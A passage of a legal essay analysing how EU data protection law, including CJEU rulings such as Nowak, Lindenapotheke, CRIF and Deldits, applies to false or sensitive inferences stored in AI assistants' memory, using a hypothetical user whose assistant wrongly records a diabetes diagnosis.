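Role-play is harder to classify. Suppose Anna plays a ship's surgeon named Mara, who is addicted to opium, in a story she writes with her assistant. The assistant's memory might store the sentence "In the user's story, Mara is addicted to opium". Mara doesn't exist, so the addiction is nobody's personal data. The sentence as a whole still relates to Anna, because it records that she is writing this story.

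If the software drops the context and stores "User is addicted to opium", the entry is a false statement about Anna that looks factual. Whether the invented detail is fiction or personal data about her health therefore depends on how the assistant words the entry, which Anna may never see.

"User is a ship's surgeon in 1805" is a borderline case. Any human reader would recognise it as fiction, which suggests that it isn't personal data on the factual-or-fictional test. But if the assistant gives Anna unguarded advice on drug doses because it has classed her as a surgeon, the sentence affects her and would count as personal data under *Nowak*.

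An assistant can also attribute a relative's real illness to the user. In one version of Anna's story, she writes "my mother has type 2 diabetes" and the assistant stores the diabetes as Anna's. The entry is inaccurate personal data about Anna, even though the diagnosis is true of her mother. This is very close to the CJEU's example of mixed-up exam scripts.

The corrected entry, "User's mother has type 2 diabetes", relates to both Anna and her mother. The CJEU accepted in *Nowak* that the same information can be personal data about several people, provided each is identifiable. Anna's mother probably is, since the provider knows who Anna is and "Anna's mother" normally refers to only one person. The provider also learns something about Anna from the entry, because type 2 diabetes runs in families.

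Her mother may never have used the assistant, so she probably doesn't know the sentence exists. Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, describes this as a general weakness of privacy laws. People can use rights such as access and correction only once a company recognises that it holds data about them, and companies generally don't have to guess whom their AI's inferences might affect. One of Dickey's examples is a smart home assistant that detects a user's spouse coming home late each night and starts recommending supplements for insomnia.

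### How a deduction can make data sensitive

The special categories of personal data in Article 9 include genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. For the other categories, the wording varies. The article covers data "revealing" a person's race, ethnicity, politics, religion, philosophical convictions or union membership, but data "concerning" their health, sex life or sexual orientation.

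A dispute in Lithuania tested whether this difference matters. The director of a publicly funded environmental organisation, called OT in the court papers, had refused to file a declaration of private interests. The law required these declarations to name the person's spouse or partner, and the ethics commission published many of them online. A reader can often deduce from a spouse's name whether someone is gay, even though the name itself is not sensitive.

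In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU held that publishing data that could indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation was processing of special category data under Article 9 of the GDPR. The Court rejected a narrower reading, under which data would be "concerning" someone's sexual orientation only if the link was direct. The GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" information about someone's health, so the Court saw no basis for treating "concerning" and "reveal" differently. *What is in a name*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, points out that the narrower reading was available, since names like Max, Alex or Pat are just combinations of letters.

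It was enough that a reader could draw the conclusion, without proof that anyone had. In Anna's case, the assistant has already drawn it and written it down.

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that the Article 9 prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it (paragraph 69). The prohibition also applies whether the information concerns a Facebook user or somebody else. Germany's competition authority had challenged Facebook's practice of collecting data on its users' visits to other websites and apps and linking them to their accounts. Some of those sites related to subjects covered by Article 9.

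Anna's provider therefore can't argue that the diabetes entry is harmless because she doesn't have diabetes, or that it never meant to collect health data. Still, the *Meta* ruling concerned real data from which someone might draw a wrong conclusion, so a provider could argue that an entry with no basis at all doesn't "reveal" anything. *Russmedia* largely rules out that argument. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the CJEU held that data which indirectly reveal something about a person's sex life fall under Article 9. The advertisement did so even though its claim was untrue. If an assistant stored "User is Catholic" without any evidence, the entry would very likely count as data about religion.

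### A medicine order and a question about metformin

The case closest to Anna's is *Lindenapotheke*, in which a German pharmacist sold non-prescription, pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that the customers' orders contained health data and that the pharmacist needed their consent. Fratini (2024) reports that the Court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, proposed treating such orders as falling outside the definition of health data. According to Bird & Bird, he reasoned that whether orders count as health data should depend on the circumstances and context. Without a prescription naming the patient, a customer might be buying the medicine for someone else.

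The CJEU (2024) did not follow this advice. An order links a named person to a medicine and the conditions it treats, so it can reveal something about that person's health. The Court accepted that there is only "a certain degree of probability" that the medicine is for the customer, but held that this was enough. It repeated that accuracy doesn't matter. It also noted that an order might reveal something about a relative's health, for instance if the customer mentions a family member in a message about the order.

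Anna's question about metformin is weaker evidence than an order, because people sometimes ask about a drug out of curiosity or for homework. But metformin requires a prescription, and a question about whether to take it with food suggests somebody is taking it. If that person is her mother, the data may still be health data, because the ruling also covers other people's health. The ruling is formally about pharmacies that sell on online platforms, so a provider could try to argue that it doesn't apply to assistants, but there is no obvious reason why the same information should be less sensitive in a chat with one.

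The CJEU's most recent ruling on health data, on 14 July 2026, concerned Austria's practice of publishing the names of athletes who break anti-doping rules, along with the length of their bans and the reasons for them (CJEU, 2026). According to MLex's *Publishing doping data complies with data rules if proportionate, EU court says* (2026), the Court found that doping data are not necessarily health data.

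ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that naming a specific substance may reveal that an athlete has a particular condition. Health data also include past health and future risks, so an inference such as "User is at risk of type 2 diabetes" would probably be health data even if the user is well today.

The table applies these rulings to some entries that an assistant might store about Anna.

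| Stored text | Personal data about Anna? | Special category data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "User has type 2 diabetes" | Yes | Yes, although it is false |
| "User may have type 2 diabetes" | Yes | Yes, because a probability is enough |
| "User asked about metformin" | Yes | Probably, because the drug points to diabetes in Anna or someone close to her |
| "User's mother has type 2 diabetes" | Yes, and about her mother too | Yes, about her mother's health |
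| "User works as a nurse" | Yes | No, because a job is not on the list |
| "User works as a parish priest" | Yes | Probably, because this job reveals a religion |
| "In the user's story, Mara is addicted to opium" | Yes, about her interests | Not on its own |

An assistant that stores "asked about metformin" instead of a diagnosis avoids making a false statement, but it probably still needs an exception under Article 9.

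### Which exceptions could apply

A provider that relies on legitimate interest for its memory feature can't use it to satisfy Article 9, because it isn't one of the article's exceptions. The most realistic exception is explicit consent. In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU said this requires the company to explain the particular processing and its purposes accurately, fully and in a way that is easy to understand.

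Claude's separate setting for sensitive topics, which is off by default, looks like an attempt to obtain consent of this kind. Whether that consent would cover a guess depends on what the user agreed to. Someone who turns the setting on so that the assistant remembers her migraines has not clearly agreed to let it infer what other illnesses she might have. Even if she had consented to the storage of health data, the accuracy principle would still apply to a false inference about her health.

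An assistant could instead ask Anna whether she has diabetes and whether she wants it to remember the answer. This would get her consent and prevent the mistake. The assistant would still have to guess before asking, but it wouldn't have to store the guess.

Another exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a page from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, reproduces the ruling that data users enter on a site count as public only if they explicitly chose beforehand to make them accessible to an unlimited number of people. A private chat does not meet that test. If Anna posted her metformin question on a public forum, she would make the question public, but not a diagnosis she never mentioned.

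The exception for healthcare covers care under EU or national law or under a contract with a health professional. A general assistant that suggests recipes provides neither kind of care. A hospital that used an assistant to help treat its patients would have a much better argument for relying on the exception.

None of this solves the problem of Anna's mother. Explicit consent has to come from the person the data describe, so Anna can't give it on her behalf. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, which should protect Anna when she types about her mother's illness but doesn't protect the company that runs the assistant.

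### The objection that almost every chat becomes sensitive

Critics of the Court's approach can fairly object that if data counts as sensitive whenever someone could deduce sensitive information from it, nearly all data is sensitive. Language models strengthen this objection because they are good at drawing conclusions from scattered details.

Suppose that 5% of an assistant's users have type 2 diabetes, and that they are twice as likely as everyone else to ask for a low-sugar cake recipe. About 9.5% of users who make this request will have diabetes, and few people would call the request health data on that basis. But if a user's history contains four independent clues of the same strength, the probability rises to about 46%, so the history as a whole might reveal an illness even if no single chat does. The CJEU has not said how probable a conclusion must be for the underlying data to count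 as health data.

In *Meta* the Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item. A long chat history will often be such a set. In the study by Dash and colleagues, more than half of the participants had special category data in their stored memories, which are much shorter than the chats they were drawn from.

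The objection has little force against an entry like "User has type 2 diabetes". The entry names the illness, so nobody has to deduce it, and even a narrower reading of Article 9 would cover it. Raw chats and entries about everyday habits are harder cases. The doping ruling gives providers some help with these, since it makes context important and shows that the Court won't treat every fact with a possible medical meaning as health data.

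Even so, a strict reading leads to odd results. If an assistant needs explicit consent from Anna's mother to process "my mother has type 2 diabetes", an email service would seem to need it to carry the same sentence. The EU's legislators probably did not intend this. The CJEU has relaxed the prohibition for search engines, which can't check every web page in advance. In *GC and Others* (2019), it held that they have to apply the prohibition when someone asks them to remove a link. A provider could ask for similar treatment for whatever users type about other people. That argument would be much weaker for the diabetes entry, because the provider's own software wrote it.

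## Whether users can find out what has been inferred

Anna can dispute "User has type 2 diabetes" only if she knows that her assistant has stored it. Under the GDPR, the provider must tell her, without being asked, some information about how it uses her data, and it must give her a copy of the data if she asks. Both duties cover inferences, but neither ensures that she will notice a false one.

### What the provider must tell her without a request

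Article 13 covers data a company collects from the person it describes, and Article 14 covers data the company obtains in some other way. Anna typed the question about metformin, but the assistant's software produced the diagnosis, so it isn't obvious which article applies to the diagnosis. In March 2024, Custers and Vrabec still considered it ambiguous whether the duty to inform people covered inferred data at all.

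The CJEU largely settled the matter that November in a Hungarian case, *Másdi*. Article 14 has an exception for data that a law expressly requires an organisation to obtain or disclose. According to DataGuidance, a legal research service, the Court held that this exception extends to data the organisation generated itself. Extending it would be unnecessary if Article 14 didn't apply to such data, and the Court has since cited *Másdi* for the general rule that it does. An AI assistant's provider can't use the exception for inferences about its users' illnesses, because no law requires it to make them.

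The notice can be quite general, though. Under Article 14 the provider must state its purposes, the categories of data and their source, normally within a month, but it doesn't have to send Anna the data. Google, for example, lists "personalised insights" among the content that Gemini generates. Anna could learn from this that Gemini draws conclusions about its users, but not that it has concluded she is diabetic.

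### What an access request adds

Under Article 15, Anna can ask a provider whether it is processing her personal data. If so, the provider must give her a copy of the data and tell her why it uses them, who receives them and, where possible, how long it will keep them. If it didn't collect the data from her, it must also give her any available information about their source. She should normally get an answer within a month.

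Information about the source would show her that the diabetes entry came from the metformin chat. If the provider could not name a source for the nurse entry, that would be good evidence that the assistant made it up.

The main ruling on what counts as a copy is the CJEU's *C-487/21 CRIF* (2023). A man asked CRIF, an Austrian company that reports on people's creditworthiness, for the emails and database extracts containing his data. CRIF sent him a summary list, and the Austrian authority thought this was enough. The CJEU held that people are entitled to a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all their data, and that a general description or a list of categories is not a copy. A company has to hand over extracts or whole documents if the person needs them to exercise their rights effectively.

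The Court also confirmed that personal data include the results of processing, such as an assessment of whether someone can pay their bills. Anna's copy must therefore contain the assistant's conclusions as well as what she typed. The Court regards context as essential to understanding data that a company generates from other data, so the provider should probably send Anna the diabetes entry together with the chat that led to it.

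### A refused phone contract

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a phone contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secret protection meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

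The agency had given CK a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. This was puzzling because the score showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment that had lost her the contract. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law by failing to explain its assessment, or at least by failing to justify not doing so. The agency still gave her no more information, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered that she had received enough.

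CK challenged the city's decision in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to supply scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

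The CJEU focused more on whether CK could understand the answer. It held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, and the agency couldn't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with another address. She could also use her ordinary right of access to get the real profile, and the agency would have to explain why it differed from the score it had sent her.

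Austrian law had generally let companies refuse access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU rejected such a blanket rule. A company that thinks an explanation contains trade secrets, or other people's data, must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This process can be very slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had first found in CK's favour, and the case then had to go back to a court in Vienna.

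The right to this kind of explanation applies mainly to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It would help Anna against an insurer whose software rejected her, but an assistant's choice of recipes for her is unlikely to qualify. Her right to a copy has no such condition. A provider would struggle to argue that the entry "User has type 2 diabetes" is a trade secret. It would have a stronger argument for its instructions to the model on what to remember, but Anna doesn't need those to see that the entry is wrong.

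### When a company can refuse a request

The GDPR lets companies refuse "excessive" requests for personal data, and the CJEU ruled on 19 March 2026 that even a person's first request can be excessive. According to the court's press release *A request for access to one’s own personal data* (2026), a man subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and requested his data thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing reports that the man routinely subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal.

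The Court held that the company must prove the abuse by showing that the person was artificially creating grounds for compensation rather than trying to check how it used the data. A public record of many similar requests and claims can count as evidence.

A provider would struggle to prove this about Anna, who has used her assistant for months and wants to know what it has stored. The case is less clear for the people who requested their ChatGPT histories for research, since checking the provider's conduct wasn't their main aim, but they weren't trying to create grounds for a compensation claim either. The Digital Omnibus could make it easier for companies to refuse such requests.

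The ruling also gives companies a reason to answer requests properly, because someone whose request they wrongly refuse can seek compensation for losing control of their data or for not knowing whether the company has processed it. That person must prove that they suffered this damage, and they get nothing if their own conduct was its determining cause.

### What the settings pages and exports contain

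OpenAI promised "more visibility and control" when it introduced ChatGPT's memory summary in June 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT’s memory works*. OpenAI describes the summary as a high-level view that may omit details, which makes it a description of the data rather than a copy under the standard in *CRIF*.

Each provider also lets users download their data. The table compares what users can see in their settings with what the providers say about the download, based on OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, Anthropic's memory page and Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data*. Google's instructions date from April 2026, and the others from November.

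| Assistant | Memory in the settings | Downloadable data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | A summary that may leave out details, or the older list of saved memories | Chat history and "other relevant account data"; OpenAI doesn't specify whether this includes the memory summary |
| Claude | Topics that, according to Anthropic, contain everything Claude remembers | Chat history and all memory data |
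| Gemini | A memory summary that eligible users can change | Chats, uploads, generated media and Gems (custom versions of Gemini); Google doesn't mention memory |

Anthropic's description comes closest to what Article 15 requires, although Jarin and colleagues found in their audit that Claude could repeat some details it did not list. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues received memory entries with their ChatGPT histories, but those entries came from the older list. The download may also include the new summary, and OpenAI could easily say so if it does.

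Anna can demand more than a standard download. She could use OpenAI's Privacy Portal, which takes requests under privacy law, to ask for every stored statement about her, including any that the summary leaves out. She should do this before she deletes anything, because OpenAI warns that an export can't restore deleted chats. If she has already deleted the metformin conversation, the copy may contain the diagnosis without the question that led to it.

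People who use an assistant through their employer can find it harder to see what it has inferred about them. If a company turns off Claude's memory for its whole organisation, Claude stops using the existing entries but doesn't delete them, and employees can no longer view them in their settings. Users of ChatGPT's business accounts can't download their data themselves, and OpenAI refers them to whoever runs the workspace. An employee may have to ask their employer what the assistant has concluded about them, which would be awkward if the conclusion concerned their health.

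### Hidden summaries and vectors

A summary that the assistant uses but doesn't display is still personal data, so the provider should include it in the copy. The GDPR has no exception for text that a company considers internal. If the summary mentions Anna's mother, the provider may have to weigh the mother's privacy too, but the CJEU has repeatedly said that such conflicts should not be a reason to withhold everything.

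Custers and Vrabec explain why businesses tend to prefer a narrower reading. Companies may treat profiles as secrets because outsiders could use them to work out how the software analyses people. But people who receive only the data they supplied learn little they didn't already know. This second point seems stronger in Anna's case, because she already knows that she asked about metformin, and a few sentences about one user would reveal very little about how the assistant works.

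Stored vectors are harder to disclose in a useful form because they consist only of numbers. A provider could send Anna an accurate copy of a thousand numbers, but she could not understand it. The CJEU requires the information to be intelligible, and it rejected a complex formula as an explanation for CK. If the provider still has the text the vector was made from, it should send that text and explain that the software uses the numbers to find related passages.

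There may be no such text if, for instance, the system stores only numbers that steer its suggestions towards low-sugar food. The provider could then run the same request for dinner ideas with and without those numbers and show Anna both results. This would be close to the comparison the Court suggested for CK. Anna would see that the system treats her differently and could ask why, though this wouldn't prove that it "believes" she has diabetes.

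The provider could also have a language model describe the numbers in plain English, but the description might be wrong. The same risk arises when a user asks an assistant what it remembers. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* suggests asking Claude to write out its memories "verbatim", as an alternative to opening the settings page. The reply is newly generated text, so it can omit an entry or include an invented one. CK's experience shows the danger of an answer that doesn't match the real profile. A provider that receives a formal request should therefore take the data directly from storage.

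If an assistant makes an inference during one reply and never stores it, there is no record to copy. But assistants may keep more of their reasoning than users expect. Google lists "model thinking steps" among the information it collects. If one of those steps includes the inference that Anna is diabetic and Google keeps it with her account, she should be able to get it through an access request, even if the inference doesn't appear in her memory summary.

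### Taking a memory to another assistant

The right to data portability in Article 20 lets people obtain their data in a machine-readable format. It covers only data that the person "provided", and only if the company processes them by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. The Article 29 Working Party counted data that a company observes as someone uses its service, such as a search history, as "provided", but excluded inferences because the company creates them. Custers and Vrabec also conclude that this right likely does not cover inferred data.

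The diabetes entry therefore isn't portable, but an entry that only repeats a birthday Anna typed should be. She can still see the diabetes entry through an access request, though perhaps not in a format that another assistant can load. She probably wouldn't want to transfer a false diagnosis, but the exclusion disadvantages users more when an inference is correct, for example when an assistant has learned over months how someone likes to have things explained.

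Providers offer more than Article 20 requires because they want to attract each other's users. Anthropic supplies a prompt that asks the user's old assistant to list every memory and anything else it has learned about the user, without summarising or omitting entries. The user pastes the result into Claude, which selects the important details and saves them as new entries. Google's *Make the switch* describes a similar method for Gemini, in which the old assistant writes a summary of the user's preferences.

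This gives Anna a chance to notice the mistake before she pastes the list. If she misses it, the mistake becomes harder to trace, because the new assistant receives the old one's guess that she had diabetes as a statement from Anna herself, with no link to the metformin chat. The new assistant's provider could reasonably say that she supplied the information. The false entry might then count as data she "provided", so she would gain a right to take it to a third assistant.

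Moving the chats instead of the memory doesn't avoid the problem. Gemini accepts the export files that ChatGPT and Claude produce, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. The export would include the metformin question, and Gemini could draw the same wrong conclusion from it. Google lets users delete individual imported chats, so Anna could remove that one, but she would have to remember which of several hundred it was.

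## Whether a wrong inference can be corrected

Suppose Anna finds "User has type 2 diabetes" and "User works as a nurse" in her assistant's memory and asks the provider to correct them. Article 16 of the GDPR gives her the right to have inaccurate data corrected, but the regulation doesn't define "inaccurate". The CJEU has held that accuracy depends on what the data are for, so the same sentence can be accurate in one file and inaccurate in another.

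### Wrong exam answers and a gender entry

In *Nowak*, the CJEU held that exam candidates can't use data protection law to correct their answers after the exam. An exam script exists to show what the candidate knew at the time, so a wrong answer is accurate data about the person who gave it. But the script would be incomplete if the institute lost some of the answers, and a comment on it would be inaccurate if it didn't reflect what the examiner thought.

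An AI provider could use the point about comments to argue that the memory entry about Anna records the model's assessment of her, as a comment records an examiner's. On that view, the entry accurately records that the model inferred she had diabetes, so she would have nothing to correct even though the inference was wrong.

*Deldits*, decided in March 2025, shows how the Court identifies a record's purpose. According to the CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), Hungary granted refugee status to an Iranian known as VP because of their transgender identity. Medical certificates stated that VP was born female but had a male gender identity. The asylum authority nevertheless registered VP as female, and in 2022 it refused to change the entry because VP had not proved they had undergone surgery.

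The Court left it to the Hungarian judges to establish what the register was for. But if its purpose was to identify VP, the entry seemed to refer to VP's lived gender identity, not the one assigned at birth. A similar dispute later reached the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court. The claimant wanted their sex changed from male to female in the country's personal data and address register, and argued that the register recorded "sex", not "sex at birth", according to EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog. Much therefore depends on who defines the purpose, because an organisation that could define it freely could make almost any entry accurate.

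Anna's provider would find it hard to claim that the memory entry only records what a model once inferred about her. The assistant uses the entry to tailor its replies to her, and for that purpose the entry has to be true.

A debugging log is different, because engineers use it to see what the software did. If the model stored "User has type 2 diabetes" on 3 March, a log recording this is accurate, and changing it would make it useless. Under one UK local authority's policy, Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council's *Right of rectification policy and procedure*, staff handling records of mistakes include both the fact that there was a mistake and the correct information. Anna could also argue that the provider has kept the log for too long. In *Nowak*, the CJEU thought that candidates might be able to have their scripts destroyed once nobody could challenge the exam result.

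### What Anna would have to prove

In *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, Häuselmann and Custers (2024) argue that people who want a correction must supply objectively verifiable evidence that the new information is accurate. They base this standard partly on European, Dutch and German court rulings about a person's ethnicity, the date a pupil left a school, and a date of birth. They acknowledge that such facts are much easier to check than many AI inferences.

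*Deldits*, which came out after their article, set a milder test. The person may have to provide "relevant and sufficient evidence that may reasonably be required" to show that the data are inaccurate. A medical certificate could be enough for VP, and Hungary could not insist on proof of surgery. The extracts in FRA's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025) add that a country can restrict the right to rectification only through legislation, not through administrative practice. A company's internal policy isn't legislation, so a provider probably can't demand more evidence than Article 16 allows. Anna doesn't have to show that the mistake harmed her, as Silva Gomes (2025) notes in *Data subject rights in the era of AI*, citing the CJEU's adviser in *Deldits*.

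Anna could take a blood test to prove that she doesn't have diabetes, but she would then be giving the provider real health data to remove a false statement. The provider's only evidence of diabetes is a question about metformin, and it normally believes what users say about themselves, so her word should be enough. The case is even stronger for the nurse entry, for which the provider has no evidence. A higher standard might be reasonable for a record that other people rely on, such as an insurer's file.

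Häuselmann and Custers identify three problems with correcting inferences. One, the verifiability problem, is that nobody can check a prediction until the predicted event has happened or failed to happen. Anna's entries don't have this problem because both describe the present, but "User will develop diabetes within ten years" would. The legal scholars Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove think such predictions are not inaccurate, and that the legal test should be whether they are fair. Häuselmann and Custers reply that accuracy in data protection law depends on what the data is used for, so it isn't simply a matter of true or false. They think the real difficulty is the lack of clear rules on how accurate data must be. This seems right, but it leaves Anna without guidance on what to write in her request.

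Häuselmann and Custers describe an "objectivity problem" with inferences about feelings. Suppose the memory contains "User is anxious about her health". Only Anna can know whether this is true, and her word is not objective evidence. But the company's evidence may be no better. Häuselmann and Custers cite a test of eight commercial systems that infer emotions from faces, in which accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%. It would be unfair to require objective proof from Anna if the company has none for its guess, and the "reasonable" evidence standard in *Deldits* leaves room to accept her word.

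A provider might call the statement about anxiety an opinion. The Data Protection Commission's *What can I do if I find personal data held about me* says that an organisation doesn't have to change a third party's opinion, such as a witness's account of a car crash, though it can add a statement from the person who disagrees. Häuselmann and Custers agree that people shouldn't be able to rewrite somebody else's value judgements, but they think it may be premature to treat AI output as opinion. The comparison with witnesses looks weak, because an investigator needs to know what each witness thought, but nobody needs to preserve a memory program's inference about Anna.

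The remaining difficulty is that Anna can't correct a statement if she doesn't know it exists or doesn't know the right answer. She knows she isn't a nurse, but she may be less certain whether she has diabetes, because people can have type 2 diabetes for years without realising it. If she has never had a test, she could ask the provider to delete the entry as unsupported instead of replacing it with "User does not have diabetes".

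Häuselmann and Custers would solve these problems by reversing the burden of proof for inferences that software produces. If Anna contested an inference, the provider would have to correct it or stop using it, unless the provider showed that its interest in keeping the inference prevailed over hers. This would suit an assistant's memory well, since a provider has little reason to insist that a user is diabetic. Oddly, though, this accuracy rule would let a provider keep a wrong inference if its interest were strong enough. The exception would make more sense if the provider also had to show that the inference was probably right.

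### A 70% chance of diabetes

Now suppose the memory contains "70% likely to have type 2 diabetes" and the system is well calibrated, meaning that 70 of every 100 users with this score have the disease. Anna is one of the other 30. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, predictions are not inaccurate if the organisation intends them as scores and not as statements of fact, and the right to rectification then doesn't apply. On this view, the fact that Anna doesn't have diabetes doesn't prove the score wrong, just as a dry day doesn't prove that a 70% chance of rain was wrong. The Article 29 Working Party took much the same view of its heart disease profile.

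If the software instead stores "User has type 2 diabetes" for all 100 users, the statement is false for 30 of them. Each of the 30 can ask for a correction, and the provider can't refuse on the grounds that the other 70 records are correct.

The UK regulator, the ICO, distinguishes statistical accuracy from accuracy in data protection law in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). The first is how often a system gives the right answer. The second requires that personal data not be "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". A system can comply with the law without being right every time, but the organisation using its results has to allow for errors.

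High statistical accuracy can also hide many false entries. If 50 of 1,000 users have diabetes, and an assistant labels 60 users diabetic and is right about 40, it has wrongly labelled 20 and missed 10. It has classified 97% of the users correctly, yet a third of its diabetes entries are false. The ICO recommends looking at more specific measures, such as precision, the share of positive results that are correct. Precision here is only 67%, and it is the better guide to how many users have a false diagnosis in the assistant's memory.

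The ICO's 2024 draft guidance said that a model's summary of customer complaints has to reflect the documents well and contain correct information about the customer, according to *The United Kingdom’s Information Commissioner’s Office has issued guidance on the accuracy* (2024), an article by the law firm Fox Rothschild. A memory summary arguably needs both kinds of accuracy too.

The ICO advises organisations to label any inference as a guess and to record which data and AI system it came from. If an organisation discovers that the data were wrong or the system was flawed, it should record that too. The ICO has been reviewing this guidance since a new UK data law came into force in June 2025. The advice would still suit an assistant's memory, where an entry could read "may have type 2 diabetes; inferred from a question about metformin on 3 March", and Anna would see immediately what had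 gone wrong.

Labelling an inference as a guess doesn't always excuse it, however, because the percentage itself may be wrong. If only 40 of every 100 users with a score of 70% have diabetes, the system is badly calibrated. Anna couldn't discover this from her own case, so a supervisory authority would have to ask for the provider's test results. The percentage would also have no basis if a language model simply made it up.

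A score can also become outdated when the user supplies new evidence. Suppose the assistant asks all 100 users with a score of 70% whether they have diabetes. The 30 without it say no, and so do 4 of the 70 who have it, perhaps because they don't know. Of the 34 who say no, 4 have diabetes, or about 12%. Once Anna has said no, a stored score of 70% no longer reflects what the provider knows. The accuracy principle requires the provider to keep data up to date where necessary, so she would have a good argument for changing the score even if it was reasonable at first.

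The software must also keep the label when it reuses the entry. If a background process shortens "may have type 2 diabetes" to "diabetic" in a summary, it turns a fair guess into a false statement. The software should also make the model check the label, which helped in Chen and colleagues' tests of personal agents.

### Correcting each copy

The false diagnosis can be in a visible memory entry, a hidden summary, an old chat or the model's weights. Articles 16 to 19 give Anna several remedies, and the table shows what they can achieve in each place.

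| Place | Rectification or an added statement (Article 16) | Restriction (Article 18) | Erasure (Article 17) | Notice to recipients (Article 19) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible memory | Replaces the sentence, or adds her objection to it | Keeps the entry out of replies while the provider checks it | Removes the entry, though it may return | Tells any company that received the entry |
| Hidden summary | Works if the provider finds and rewrites the passage | Stops the assistant from using the summary or the disputed part | Removes the passage or the whole summary | Tells any company that received the summary |
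| Old chats | Leaves her own words alone, but can add whom they were about | Stops memory software from reading the chat | Removes the source of the mistake, along with a chat she may want | Tells any company that received the chat |
| Weights | Requires retraining or similar methods | Could mean blocking certain outputs | Requires retraining or similar methods | Tells companies that received the model |

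The provider could rectify the visible diabetes entry to read "User asked about metformin on behalf of someone else", which is accurate and avoids naming Anna's mother. The nurse entry has no such factual basis. The provider could replace "nurse" with Anna's real job, but she may not want to reveal it. Erasure is simpler, and the accuracy principle already provides for it. Article 17 could also require erasure of the diabetes entry, as unlawfully processed data, if no exception in Article 9 applied.

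The right to add a supplementary statement is most useful when an entry is true but misleading. Silva Gomes gives the example of someone sued over a debt that turns out to be another person's. A record of the lawsuit is correct but misleading without the result, so Silva Gomes would treat it as incomplete. The entry "User asked about metformin" is similarly misleading if the user was asking for someone else, and adding "on behalf of someone else" would complete it.

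Adding a person's statement to a false entry is a poor remedy. Some scholars have proposed keeping both the company's version and the person's, but Häuselmann and Custers object that it is unclear what the company must then do with the person's version. An assistant's memory might add both "User has type 2 diabetes" and "User says she does not have diabetes" to the context, and the model could rely on either. If the software retrieved only the first sentence, the user's objection would have no effect.

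Restriction is a temporary remedy. While the provider is checking a disputed entry, it may store the entry but generally may not use it without Anna's consent. If the diagnosis is in a separate memory entry, the software can stop adding that entry to the context. A hidden summary is harder to restrict because the diagnosis may have affected several sentences, and the provider may have to stop using the whole summary during the check.

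If the provider decides that the entry is accurate, the ICO says it should explain why and tell Anna that she can complain to the supervisory authority or go to court. The ICO also considers it good practice to note in the record that she disputes the entry. Silva Gomes cites similar European guidance that, until an authority or court decides, the organisation should not present the disputed data as correct, especially to others.

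Article 19 requires the provider to tell each recipient about a correction, erasure or restriction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the assistant gave an insurer the diabetes entry, the provider would have to notify the insurer. The duty is less clear for a hotel that received only a request for a low-sugar breakfast, because the request never mentioned diabetes. If Anna pasted her memories into another company's assistant herself, the old provider may not know that the other company has them, and she would have to ask that company for a correction too.

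Correcting the original sentence may also leave in place conclusions that the software drew from it. From "User has type 2 diabetes", the assistant might have derived "User avoids sugar" and "User is managing a long-term illness". If either is false, it is inaccurate personal data and Anna can ask for it to be corrected too, but she has to find it first. UK law deals with such conclusions more directly, because a regulator that orders an organisation to correct inaccurate data can also order it to correct or erase opinions that appear to be based on that data, according to the text published by Better Regulation, a legal information service. To comply reliably, memory software would need to record which entries it had derived from which.

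### Why a deleted entry can return

Even if deletion removes every copy of the entry, the assistant may make the same wrong inference from the metformin chat the next time it rewrites its summary of Anna. This new error differs from the leakage that Jarin and colleagues found after deletion.

The risk grows each time the software rereads her chats. Suppose each rewrite has only a 5% chance of producing the diabetes entry, and that the rewrites are independent of each other. The chance that it appears at least once in 30 rewrites is

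1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

or about 79%. Real rewrites won't be fully independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why one successful deletion doesn't prove much.

Anna can't fix the wrong inference by correcting the chat, because the chat accurately records what she typed. In a credit-scoring case, an adviser to the CJEU suggested that people could use the right to rectification if the data behind their score were wrong. Häuselmann and Custers criticise this suggestion for implicitly excluding the score itself, and the Court's judgment did not address whether the right covers the score. If the right covered only the input data, Anna could not use it to correct the inference.

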